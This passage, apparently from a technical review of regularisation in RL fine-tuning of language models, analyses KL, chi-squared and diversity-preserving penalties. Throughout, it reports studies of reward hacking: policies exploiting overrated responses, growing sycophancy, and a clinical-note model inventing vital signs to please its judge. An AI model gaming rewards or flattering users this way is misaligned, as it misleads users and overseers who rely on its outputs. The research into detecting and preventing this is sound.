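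$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\ e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}.$$

A behaviour becomes more common if it correlates positively with the exponentiated reward, e^(r/β), among the reference policy's responses. For a yes-or-no behaviour, optimisation multiplies the odds by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's responses that show the behaviour and m₀ is the average over those that do not.

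Suppose the reference policy agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreeing responses 0.05 too high but otherwise scores them the same as the rest. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gap corresponds to a preference of about 51 to 49 for agreement. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.05/β), which raises the rate to 21% at β = 1, 29% at β = 0.1, 40% at β = 0.05 and 97% at β = 0.01. When β is large, the rate rises by roughly p(1−p) times the gap in average reward, divided by β, where p is the reference policy's rate. If the reference policy almost never agrees with mistakes, the rate therefore rises little at first as β is lowered from a large value.

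Shapira and colleagues point out that whether the odds of agreement rise or fall can depend on β. Suppose corrections score 0.1 higher on average, but the scores of agreeing responses are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.4. If both are normal, the odds of agreement change by a factor of exp(−0.1/β + 0.045/β²). They fall slightly at β = 1, as the average rewards would suggest, but grow 33-fold at β = 0.1, because a low β gives the very highest scores the most weight and more of those scores belong to agreeing responses.

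The bias can come from the labellers. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits, the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting responses equals the average log-odds that people prefer agreement. This average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose people prefer agreement 60% of the time when it is compared with nine tenths of the corrections, but only 1% of the time when it is compared with the rest. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average reward is about 0.1 lower.

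To measure the bias, the researchers prompted models to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question in which the user had expressed a wrong belief or challenged an answer, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling made the policy more sycophantic on those prompts as n grew and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic than its starting model, but the two differ in much more than regularisation strength, and the researchers did not train policies at different values of β.

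They also derive the smallest correction that stops the amplification: subtract β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every agreeing response whenever this quantity is positive. In the example with a bias of 0.05, the correction is exactly 0.05 at every β. The corrected optimum is the closest policy in KL to the uncorrected optimum among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference. They did not test this correction in training. It needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy may also learn to exploit the detector's errors.

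### When no β is large enough

In these examples, a large enough β keeps the damage small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a case in which none does. A reward is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so that for every t > 0

$$e^{tx}\,P_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r > x) \to \infty.$$

Their construction takes a high threshold x and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/x, leaving the policy otherwise unchanged. The average proxy reward rises by about c or more. The cost is

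$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{c}{x}\,\log\frac{c/x}{P_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r>x)}.$$

If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, the logarithm of 1/P(reward > x) grows more slowly than x, so the KL divergence needed for a fixed gain in expected proxy reward tends to zero as the threshold x rises. Suppose the reference policy scores above x with probability x⁻³. Raising the probability of a score above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 1 in 100,000 adds at least 10 units of expected proxy reward and requires about 0.0003 nats of KL divergence. Raising the probability of a score above a billion to 1 in a million adds at least 1,000 units and requires only about 0.00005 nats.

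Both policies are almost the same as the reference. If the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the square-root ceiling limits its change at 0.0003 nats to about 0.02. The policy therefore earns a very large proxy reward with almost no improvement in true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

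The formula for the optimal policy also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, because its normalising constant, the average of e^(r/β) under the reference policy, is infinite at every β. The objective then has no maximum, since a policy can have arbitrarily high expected reward with an arbitrarily small KL penalty. In the borderline case of an exponential tail, which falls like e^(−x/θ), the constant is finite only when β is greater than θ.

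The theorem shows that these useless policies exist and can achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward, but it does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL would both grow without limit, possibly with some gain in true reward. If training instead holds KL near a fixed target, they expect little gain in true reward, because making a rare exploit more extreme would then raise proxy reward more than improving ordinary responses would.

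### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Capping response length makes the number of possible responses finite, so the rewards of any real model are bounded and the normalising constant is finite. A verifiable reward of 0 or 1 is bounded by design. Hubinger and colleagues recommend bounded rewards because the bound limits how far the reward can move the optimal policy from the original model. Heavy tails can still matter in practice if scores follow a heavy-tailed shape up to large enough values.

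Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, as did a smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for strings with very high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. Using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence but raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find better exploits, but this evidence suggests light tails.

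Kwa and colleagues prove that if a proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and true reward has no upper limit, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β shrinks. (The tails must be thinner than exponential for that policy to exist at every β.) Without independence, light tails are not enough to make a proxy safe. In their counterexample, true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the proxy is unbiased at every level of quality but makes errors only on responses within one standard deviation of the average. Nearly all of the very highest scores then belong to these middling responses when they have large positive errors, so selecting for an extreme score yields average quality.

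They suggest that this kind of dependence explains why gold reward fell in the 2022 experiments even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. This seems right, and it makes heavy tails a less pressing worry than dependence for current reward models. It also limits how much clipping extreme scores can help, since the exploit in the opening example scored only half a point more than a good response.

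### Chi-squared penalties

A developer can check a reward model's errors on the reference policy's responses, but what matters is the average error on the new policy's responses. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality links the two:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\varepsilon]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]\cdot \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\varepsilon^2]}.$$

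The first factor under the root is the average probability ratio, which equals one plus the chi-squared divergence in its usual form. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it increases very little when a response becomes vastly more likely but remains rare. In the first heavy-tailed example, the KL is only 0.0003 nats, but the average ratio is about 100 million.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a chi-squared divergence penalty to the KL penalty. If rewards have range R, the optimal policy can then make a response at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as it is under the reference policy, whereas a KL penalty alone allows a factor of e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

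The opening example shows how this helps. Take a chi-squared penalty alone, equal to β/2 times the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference policy. Its optimum is a straight-line function of the reward, cut off at zero:

$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(y)-\Lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. At β = 0.1, this policy gives the good response 98.5% of the time and the exploit 1.5% of the time, for a true reward of 0.97. No β achieves more than 0.76 with a KL penalty. The chi-squared optimum still has a true reward of 0.88 at β = 0.01, although it too fails eventually, with the exploit at 50.5% by β = 0.001.

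The advantage comes from limiting how much probability rare responses with outstanding scores can gain, so the penalty would limit a rare and truly outstanding response just as much. The advantage also disappears when rewards are 0 and 1, because tied responses keep their reference proportions under both penalties. The two penalties then produce the same policies at different values of β.

Huang and colleagues apply the idea to DPO by replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. They prove that, with n comparisons and a well-chosen β, the trained policy falls short of any rival policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is the rival's own average probability ratio. For DPO, C is replaced by the largest ratio among all the policies it might have learned. The bound's constant grows as e^(2R), and they say it is unclear how to choose the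 best β from data. The case for the method is mainly theoretical, as they tested it on one summarisation task.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a definition. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and *reward hacking* occurs when optimising it leaves the true reward below the reference's. Let ρ be the correlation, and measure both gains in standard deviations under the reference. Splitting the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder, and applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the remainder, gives

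$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where χ² is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the matching regularisation strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1−ρ²), so a better proxy needs less regularisation.

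In the opening example, the bound guarantees that the KL-regularised optimum has a true reward of at least 0.67 at β = 0.25 and at least −0.20 at β = 0.1. The actual values are 0.75 and −0.19. But the bound can quickly become useless as KL grows. If proxy rewards are normally distributed, χ² for the KL-regularised optimum is e^(2KL) − 1, which is about 500 million at a KL of 10 nats.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on RLHF and on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation. In tasks with many steps, they apply the penalty to the states a policy reaches as well as to its actions. This protected true reward better than the usual penalty on actions in every setting. A chi-squared penalty was generally less sensitive than KL to the choice of coefficient and often achieved a higher true reward. Part of the benefit therefore comes from including states in the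 penalty. This matters less for a language model, because its state is the text so far, which is a record of the model's own choices.

### Labelling the responses that training will favour

Both penalties take the reward's errors as given. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, instead spend a small budget of expert labels on repairing the reward before training, and ask which responses the experts should see. Let Q be the distribution that supplies those responses and r the repaired reward. They prove that the optimal policy for r falls short of the best achievable score on the true objective by at most

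$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\; C_Q\; \mathrm{Var}_Q(v - r).$$

The variance measures the remaining error on the kind of responses the experts labelled. C_Q is the largest ratio of a response's probability under an optimal policy to its probability under Q, taken over all rewards on the straight line from r to v. If Q is the original model, C_Q can be very large, because training may favour responses that the original model almost never produces.

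*Envelope sampling* chooses Q to minimise the worst-case value of this ratio, assuming that the true and repaired rewards both lie within a certain distance of the current judge. It samples each response in proportion to the highest probability that the optimal policy for any such reward would assign it. In practice, this means drawing responses from a model already optimised against the flawed judge and keeping its less likely ones more often. If the original model gives K equally rare bad responses with total probability q, finding them all takes on the order of (K/q) log K labels when sampling from that model, but only K log K when sampling from the envelope.

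Their main experiment trained Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes from transcripts of consultations. The judge, another language model, rewarded complete documentation and so overrated notes with invented vital signs. GPT-5.6 Terra provided the reference scores in place of physicians, and a related model rewrote the judge's instructions based on just eight scored notes. When those eight came from the original model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% after training, and the reference score fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When they came from the envelope, the share fell to 1.0% and the score rose to 0.658, both only slightly better than before training.

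A second experiment had Qwen3.8-27B answer trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, with a judge that rewarded agreement with the user. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and the optimal policy for the judge at β = 0.25 was wrong 37.7% of the time. After 256 labels on the original model's answers, the error was still above 33%, while the same number of envelope labels reduced it to 2.1%. Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated every policy exactly, so this is a clean test of which answers to label. It is also an easy test, because there were only 116 possible answers and each label completely fixed the reward for its answer.

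The guarantee depends on the true reward being close to the judge's, which the researchers acknowledge is usually impossible to verify. An exploit that the judge overrates by more than the researchers allow for could still go unlabelled. They found that the envelope's extra weight on unlikely responses was necessary when the judge overrated several kinds of bad response by different amounts. If they instead label the output of the model optimised against the judge, the most overrated kind dominates the sample, and the others can still be exploited in the next round of training.

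## Can the objective be changed to keep several good responses?

Yes, the objective can be changed in several ways. A chi-squared penalty limits how much probability one outstanding response can gain, but it leaves tied responses in their reference proportions. Other methods, designed more directly for variety, change the reward, the weights inside the KL penalty, the divergence that training minimises, or the responses that the penalty covers.

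The earlier example with two correct methods shows what each change does. The reference policy uses method A 38% of the time, uses method B 2% of the time, and gives a wrong answer the other 60%, so A is 19 times as likely as B. An ordinary KL penalty keeps that ratio at every β. For simplicity, the calculations below treat each method as a single response.

### Raising the reward of rarer good responses

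GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold τ for a good response. It also picks an *anchor* z, which is the response most likely under the reference policy among those that pass. The new reward is

$$\bar r(y) = \begin{cases} r(y) & \text{if } r(y) < \tau\\[2pt] r(z) + \beta\log\dfrac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} & \text{if } r(y) \ge \tau. \end{cases}$$

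Putting this into the KL-only formula cancels the reference probability of every passing response:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on y, so all passing responses are equally likely under the optimal policy. In the example, A is the anchor and B's reward rises from 1 to 1 + β log 19. The new reward is 1.29 at β = 0.1 and only 1.003 at β = 0.001, and in both cases it turns a ratio of 19 to 1 into an even split. A small correction is enough at low β because the optimal policy is very sensitive to reward differences there, which is also why a low β is dangerous.

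In training, the anchor comes from the current batch of samples. If the reward has no natural threshold, an upper percentile of the batch's rewards can serve as one.

On the "1 or 2" task, where nearly all the ordinary runs settled on one number, many MARA runs learned to give 1s and 2s about equally often, and they still learned the required format. GX-Chen and colleagues also added MARA to their chat experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, using a second reward model as a check on the first:

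| Model | Training reward | Second reward model | Distinct responses out of ten | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

Semantic diversity, which measures how much the responses differ in meaning, did not improve. Both MARA versions scored below the base model and no higher than GRPO. The standard errors are about 0.25 for distinct responses and 0.1 for the second reward model, so the forward version's lead over RLOO is about two standard errors on both measures. The usual version's lead could easily be noise.

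The third test was molecule design, where the aim is to find as many different high-scoring molecules as possible with a fixed number of evaluations. Adding MARA to REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method for this purpose, raised the average number of such molecules by 4% to 12% across two tasks and two score thresholds, and reduced the average number of evaluations needed to find them. Broader measures of structural variety hardly changed, though on one task the number of structurally separate clusters fell from 67 to 59.

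Equal probability is a sensible goal for molecules, or for the numbers 1 and 2, but much less so for long pieces of text. For a passing response, the new reward cancels the cross-entropy half of the KL penalty and leaves only the entropy half, so MARA is an entropy bonus restricted to passing responses. If the checker tests only the final answer, MARA can favour gibberish that ends in the right number, just as an ordinary entropy bonus can. At β = 0.1, a correct response that is 50 nats less likely than the anchor gets a bonus of 5, which is five times the reward for being correct.

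The threshold also discards the reward's ranking of the responses that pass. In the earlier example of a flawed reward model, a good response had a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while an exploit had a proxy reward of 1.5 and a true reward of −1. If both pass, MARA makes them equally likely, so the average true reward is zero at every β. The ordinary penalty gives a much higher average true reward at β = 0.25 and a much lower one at β = 0.05.

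### Separate weights for entropy and cross-entropy

Slocum and colleagues instead give the two halves of the KL penalty their own weights, in a method they call Soft Preference Learning. In the notation used here, the weight on cross-entropy is β and the weight on entropy is β + η. The optimum is therefore the formula with both regularisers, which can also be written as

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \left[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\right]^{1/T}, \qquad T = \frac{\beta+\eta}{\beta}.$$

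The expression in brackets is the KL-only optimum, so T acts as a temperature on whole responses. The usual sampling temperature flattens each next-token distribution separately, which can produce an absurd token at any position. Flattening the distribution over whole responses never changes which of two responses is more likely. At T = 2, the ratio of method A's probability to method B's falls from 19 to √19, about 4.4.

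Flattening the optimal policy also makes it wrong more often. At β = 0.1, the KL-only optimum is wrong less than 0.01% of the time. At T = 2, this rises to 0.7% if all the wrong answers are a single response. If they are a million equally likely strings, flattening makes their combined weight a thousand times larger than in the single-response case, and the optimal policy is wrong 87% of the time. Wrong answers are usually more varied than right ones, so this is a real concern for the exact optimum.

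The trained models did far better than that calculation suggests. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model at β = 0.1 with T between 1 and 11, and report that its output never became mostly nonsense. This is probably because they used a variant of the DPO loss, which compares only recorded responses, so training never samples the nonsense that dominates the exact optimum. The variant also has the same problem as DPO with unanimous labels, whatever the two weights are.

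They compared the method with DPO sampled at higher token temperatures, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. Their method gave the better trade-off between quality and diversity on all nine pairings of these measures. When the comparison also included sampling rules that cut off unlikely tokens, which require no extra training, it beat every alternative on only six of the nine.

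In mathematics, ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium problems, but the new method did better on the hardest grade-school problems. With 128 attempts per problem, it beat DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised token temperature by 4%, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt result with only 84 attempts. Single-attempt accuracy was lower at higher temperatures, as the formula suggests. On multiple-choice questions, the method corrected some of DPO's overconfidence, with similar accuracy.

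### Aiming at the filtered model

The filtered model, π_f, is the reference policy restricted to correct responses. Dymetman points out that forward KL, KL(π_f, π), averages over correct responses only, so it is a usable objective for an ordinary language model. Reverse KL, KL(π, π_f), is infinite for any model that can make an error, so the filtered model cannot be its direct target.

Kruszewski and colleagues train on a family of measures called α-divergences, which run from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. Their algorithm samples from the current policy and reinforces each correct response with a weight of

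$$w(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_f(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha}.$$

Suppose the policy has drifted during training until it gives method A a probability of 99.9% and method B 0.1%, while the filtered model gives method B 5%. At α = 0, each sampled B has a weight of 50 and each A a weight of 0.95, which pulls the policy back. At α = 0.5, the weights are 7.1 and 0.98. At α = 0.999, both are almost 1, and training amounts to maximising the reward with no penalty. Very large weights make training unstable, so the researchers cap them, effectively at 11.

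This method has no β. If the policy can represent the filtered model, that model is the optimum at every α below 1, and method A stays 19 times as likely as method B. α still affects the path of training and, if the policy can't represent the filtered model, the kind of error it makes. At a low α, such a policy tends to cover all the correct responses but also produce some wrong ones. Raising α tends to reduce the wrong responses but leave out some correct ones.

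Computing the weights requires the filtered model's probabilities, which depend on the reference policy's success rate on each problem. The researchers estimated this rate from four samples per problem during training and found no clear benefit from using 128.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and tested it on 200 theorems:

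| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |

As α rises, the model proves more theorems on the first attempt and fewer in 256 attempts. This trade-off is much clearer than the advantage over an ordinary KL penalty. GRPO with β = 0.1 came within 1.3 percentage points of the α = 0.25 model on one attempt, and within three theorems on 256. A rival method that gives extra reward to unlikely proofs scored 67.7% on one attempt and 86.0% on 256, almost the same as α = 0.9. The main practical gain is that a single setting, α, moves the model smoothly between the two goals.

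Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether a low α helps by changing the best policy a limited model can reach or by changing the path of training. Raising α gradually during a run would help to separate the two explanations. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at a high α throughout, that would show that the path matters.

### Rehearsing problems the model can already solve

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, change both the divergence and the prompts it applies to. Before training, they sample several responses to each prompt and separate the prompts the model nearly always answers correctly from the harder ones. On the harder prompts, they maximise reward with no penalty. On the easier prompts, they drop the reward and minimise only a divergence from the original model, using one stored correct response per prompt.

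They try two divergences. The forward KL version raises the probability of the stored response, which is ordinary supervised training on the model's own past answers. For a single prompt considered alone, the optimal policy gives that response every time, so any variety this version preserves must come from training on many prompts with shared weights. The other version uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. Its loss on a stored response is lowest when the response keeps its original probability, so it fits the stated aim better.

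On the hard prompts, every policy that is always correct is optimal, whether it uses one solution or many. The objective therefore does nothing to preserve variety there, and any variety depends on what the model retains from rehearsal on the easier prompts.

Li and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and on writing database queries. Models trained with the usual penalty, or with none, could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training. They report that their method beat GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k, and performed better on tasks unlike the training data. The method changes the prompts as well as the divergence, so its advantage over the usual penalty may not come from the direction of the KL divergence.

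A later test of the Jensen–Shannon penalty was less encouraging. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* added the penalty to GRPO on Qwen3-4B. Accuracy was 3.3 percentage points lower than plain GRPO's on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition and 3.3 points higher on the 2025 one, and the run still collapsed late in training. The Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed log 2, so the penalty is at most about 0.69β, even for complete collapse.

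### Dividing the reward by the outcome's probability

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes *inverse probability scaling*, which divides an outcome's reward by its current probability. This cancels the factor that gives more probable outcomes larger updates. An outcome is whatever the developer wants to vary, such as the final answer or the molecule, and many different responses can have the same outcome.

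Let p_i be the probability of outcome i and r_i its reward. The scaled reward is r_i/p_i, and its average over the policy is the sum of all the rewards. The push on the outcome's logit is its probability times its advantage:

$$p_i\left(\frac{r_i}{p_i} - \sum_k r_k\right) = r_i - p_i\sum_k r_k.$$

The right-hand side is zero when p_i = r_i/Σr_k, so training converges to probabilities proportional to rewards. It is also the gradient of Σ r_i log p_i. The method therefore minimises a forward KL divergence to a fixed target, much like α-divergence training at α = 0, except that the target does not depend on the reference policy's probabilities.

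The algorithm estimates p_i from the group of responses that GRPO samples anyway. If eight samples contain six 1s and two 2s, the reward is 1.33 for each 1 and 4 for each 2, so the total reward is the same for both numbers. This works only if outcomes recur within a group. If the developer counted every long response as its own outcome, all eight would have an estimated probability of one eighth and the scaling would have no effect. If the outcome is the final answer to a mathematics problem, there is only one correct outcome, and the scaling does not preserve variety in the methods used to reach it.

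A target proportional to reward has two further drawbacks. It depends on the reward's zero point, which is arbitrary for a reward model fitted to preferences. Rewards of 1 and 0 give a split of 100% to 0%, but adding 5 to both gives 55% to 45%. The target can also put most of the probability on low-reward outcomes if there are many of them. One outcome with reward 1 gets only 9% of the probability if there are a thousand others with reward 0.01.

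The clearest evidence comes from a grid world with several equally good destinations, where the ideal distribution is known. On a two-dimensional grid, GRPO converged on one destination, while the scaled version covered them all and reduced the distance from the ideal distribution by almost 90%. On a four-dimensional grid, the reduction was about 29%. The paper also reports less collapse on molecule design and on a benchmark where language models must propose many valid hypotheses, with performance at least equal to the baseline's.

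The method needs no KL penalty to prevent collapse. A developer can still add one, and β then controls how far the resulting policy moves from the reward-proportional target towards the reference policy.

### Penalising changes only among correct responses

An ordinary KL penalty charges the policy for becoming more accurate as well as for losing variety. With a verifiable reward, the two charges separate exactly. Let q and ρ be the accuracy of the reference and the policy, and let the superscripts + and − mark their correct and incorrect responses. Then

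$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \underbrace{\rho\log\frac{\rho}{q} + (1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{1-q}}_{\text{change in accuracy}} + \rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+,\pi^+_{\text{ref}}) + (1-\rho)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-,\pi^-_{\text{ref}}).$$

Huang and colleagues propose *conditional KL*, which penalises only KL(π⁺, π⁺_ref), the change in proportions among correct responses. The objective becomes ρ − β KL(π⁺, π⁺_ref). A policy can raise its accuracy without changing those proportions, so the filtered model maximises both terms at once and is optimal at every positive β. In the example, the ordinary optimum at β = 1 is wrong 36% of the time, while the conditional optimum is never wrong and still gives method A 19 times as often as method B.

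For each correct response in a group, the method computes the log-ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, and subtracts the average log-ratio over the correct responses. It then lowers that response's reward by β times the difference, so a correct response loses reward only if its log-ratio is above the average.

The penalty applies only when a group contains at least two correct responses, and its expected strength grows with their number. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, only about 6% of groups of eight contain two or more correct responses. The penalty therefore rarely applies to hard problems until the model has improved, and by then the model may already have lost a rare method.

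Huang and colleagues tested conditional KL in their experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. At β = 1, it preserved variety among correct responses about as well as the ordinary penalty at β = 0.3, with consistently higher accuracy. It also achieved better pass@k on three other problem sets. It still limited accuracy somewhat, which the researchers attribute to shared weights.

### Balancing whole strategies

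A policy can keep producing many differently worded responses and still lose an entire approach to a problem. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* therefore works with strategies, which it defines as groups of responses that a training update tends to reinforce or suppress together. In its tests, correct responses that used the same recognisable method were mostly reinforced or suppressed together, so the paper uses methods as a practical substitute for strategies.

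Their technique, Mesh Learning, has two parts. Before training, another language model writes four short descriptions of possible approaches to each problem, with no calculations or answers. Each description then introduces its own set of sampled solutions. During training, a regulariser compares how much each strategy has grown. For strategy i, let g_i be the average gain in log-probability of its correct responses since the start. With m strategies, the regulariser pushes down on g_i in proportion to

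$$\frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}} - \frac{1}{m}.$$

If one of four strategies has gained 2 nats and the others nothing, the first term is 0.71 for the leading strategy and 0.10 for each of the others, so the regulariser holds back the leader and raises the rest. If all four gain equally, the regulariser has no effect, so like conditional KL it does not penalise shared improvement. It pushes the strategies toward equal growth rather than equal shares, so a strategy that was rare at the start can remain rare.

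The paper also proves that a fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty cannot prevent concentration on one strategy if the best strategy's reward lead is large enough relative to β. For KL, this applies the earlier result for a single best response to strategies. The result does not cover exact ties.

On the 2026 AIME, Qwen3-4B reached 56.7% with Mesh Learning, compared with 43.3% for the best alternative. Qwen2.5-7B reached 13.3%, compared with 10.0%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gaps are about four problems for Qwen3-4B and one for Qwen2.5-7B. Gains on larger test sets were smaller but consistent, and the method also helped a Phi model and carried over to programming. With 128 attempts per problem, Mesh Learning's lead with Qwen3-4B on the 2026 AIME grew to 32.6 percentage points, which fits the claim that the method preserves different approaches.

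Giving GRPO the same descriptions without the regulariser left its accuracy on that test at 43.3%, so the descriptions alone do not explain the gain. The regulariser's weight of 0.00001 is puzzlingly small. Under the paper's formulas, the reward would influence a response thousands of times more strongly than the regulariser. The two would be comparable only if the software averages the reward term over the thousands of tokens in a response. Replication by another group would be especially useful.

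### Which methods still depend on the coefficient?

Exact ties are the easy case. A harder test is the earlier near-tie, in which method A earns an extra 0.01 for tidiness and β is 0.001. The optimal ratios of method A to method B are:

| Method | Exact tie | Method A earns 0.01 more |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary KL penalty | 19 to 1 | 420,000 to 1 |
| MARA | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Separate weights, η = β | 4.4 to 1 | 650 to 1 |
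| α-divergence training | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 1 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 |
| Conditional KL | 19 to 1 | 420,000 to 1 |
| Strategy balancing, weight 0.00001 | 19 to 1 | about 2,000 to 1 |

α-divergence training and inverse probability scaling remove β altogether. The first does so by counting every response as simply right or wrong, so it ignores the bonus, and the second by making probability proportional to reward instead of exponential in it. MARA removes β's influence on the ratio between good responses, but β still sets the error rate, and the reward correction must use the same β as the penalty.

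Giving the KL and entropy terms separate weights does not solve the problem, because the ratio between two responses' probabilities then depends on both weights. Strategy balancing does not solve it either, but its ratio grows only in proportion to one over the regulariser's weight, whereas the ratio under the ordinary penalty grows exponentially in 1/β.

Conditional KL allows a large β without reducing accuracy at the optimum. The last column does not show this advantage over the ordinary penalty because it compares the two at the same β. At β = 1, the near-tie gives a ratio of 19.2 to 1 with no errors, which no setting of the ordinary penalty can match.

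Most of these results come from small models. The language-model tests of separate weights, α-divergence training and strategy balancing used models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The tests of MARA went up to 3 billion, and those of conditional KL up to 1.7 billion. Li and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, but their method offers the weakest guarantee about the optimum.

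## How is the regularisation strength chosen in practice?

Developers usually try a few values of β, copy one from an earlier recipe, or drop the penalty. Copying is risky because the β in a configuration file is only one of several things that determine the penalty's strength.

### What sets the effective strength

Because β is measured in units of reward, a checker that gives 2 points for a correct answer halves the effective β compared with one that gives 1 point.

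GRPO rescales rewards automatically. For each prompt, it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If rewards are 1 and 0 and the policy solves the prompt with probability p, the standard deviation is about √(p(1−p)). Dividing by it widens the gap between a correct and an incorrect response from 1 to 1/√(p(1−p)). In terms of the original reward, the penalty then has the strength

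$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

At β = 0.04, this is 0.020 for a prompt that the policy solves 50% of the time, 0.012 at 10% and 0.004 at 1%. Group size limits how small the divisor can get, because the smallest non-zero standard deviation occurs when one response differs from all the others. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the division multiplies advantages by up to about 3 for groups of 8 and about 10 for groups of 64 to 128. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, therefore applies a penalty two to three times as strong as GRPO's at the same β when groups have eight responses.

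The division also changes which prompts move furthest from the reference. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) shows that when β is large, the divergence between the starting policy and the optimal one is about 1/(2β²) on every prompt with the division, and about p(1−p)/(2β²) without it. A single β on the raw reward gives the highest average reward for a given average KL. GRPO loses some of that efficiency and makes larger changes on prompts that the model almost always fails or solves.

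Because p changes during training, so does the effective β. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, expresses the optimal policy for each round of GRPO in terms of the previous round's success rate, and proves that the success rate settles at a value above the reference's. Suppose the reference succeeds 10% of the time. At β = 1, the success rate settles at about 45%, compared with 23% for the same β without the division. At β = 0.5, the undivided reward gives 45%, but with the division the success rate climbs towards 100%, because the divisor shrinks as errors disappear and weakens the penalty further. (Group size again limits this in practice.)

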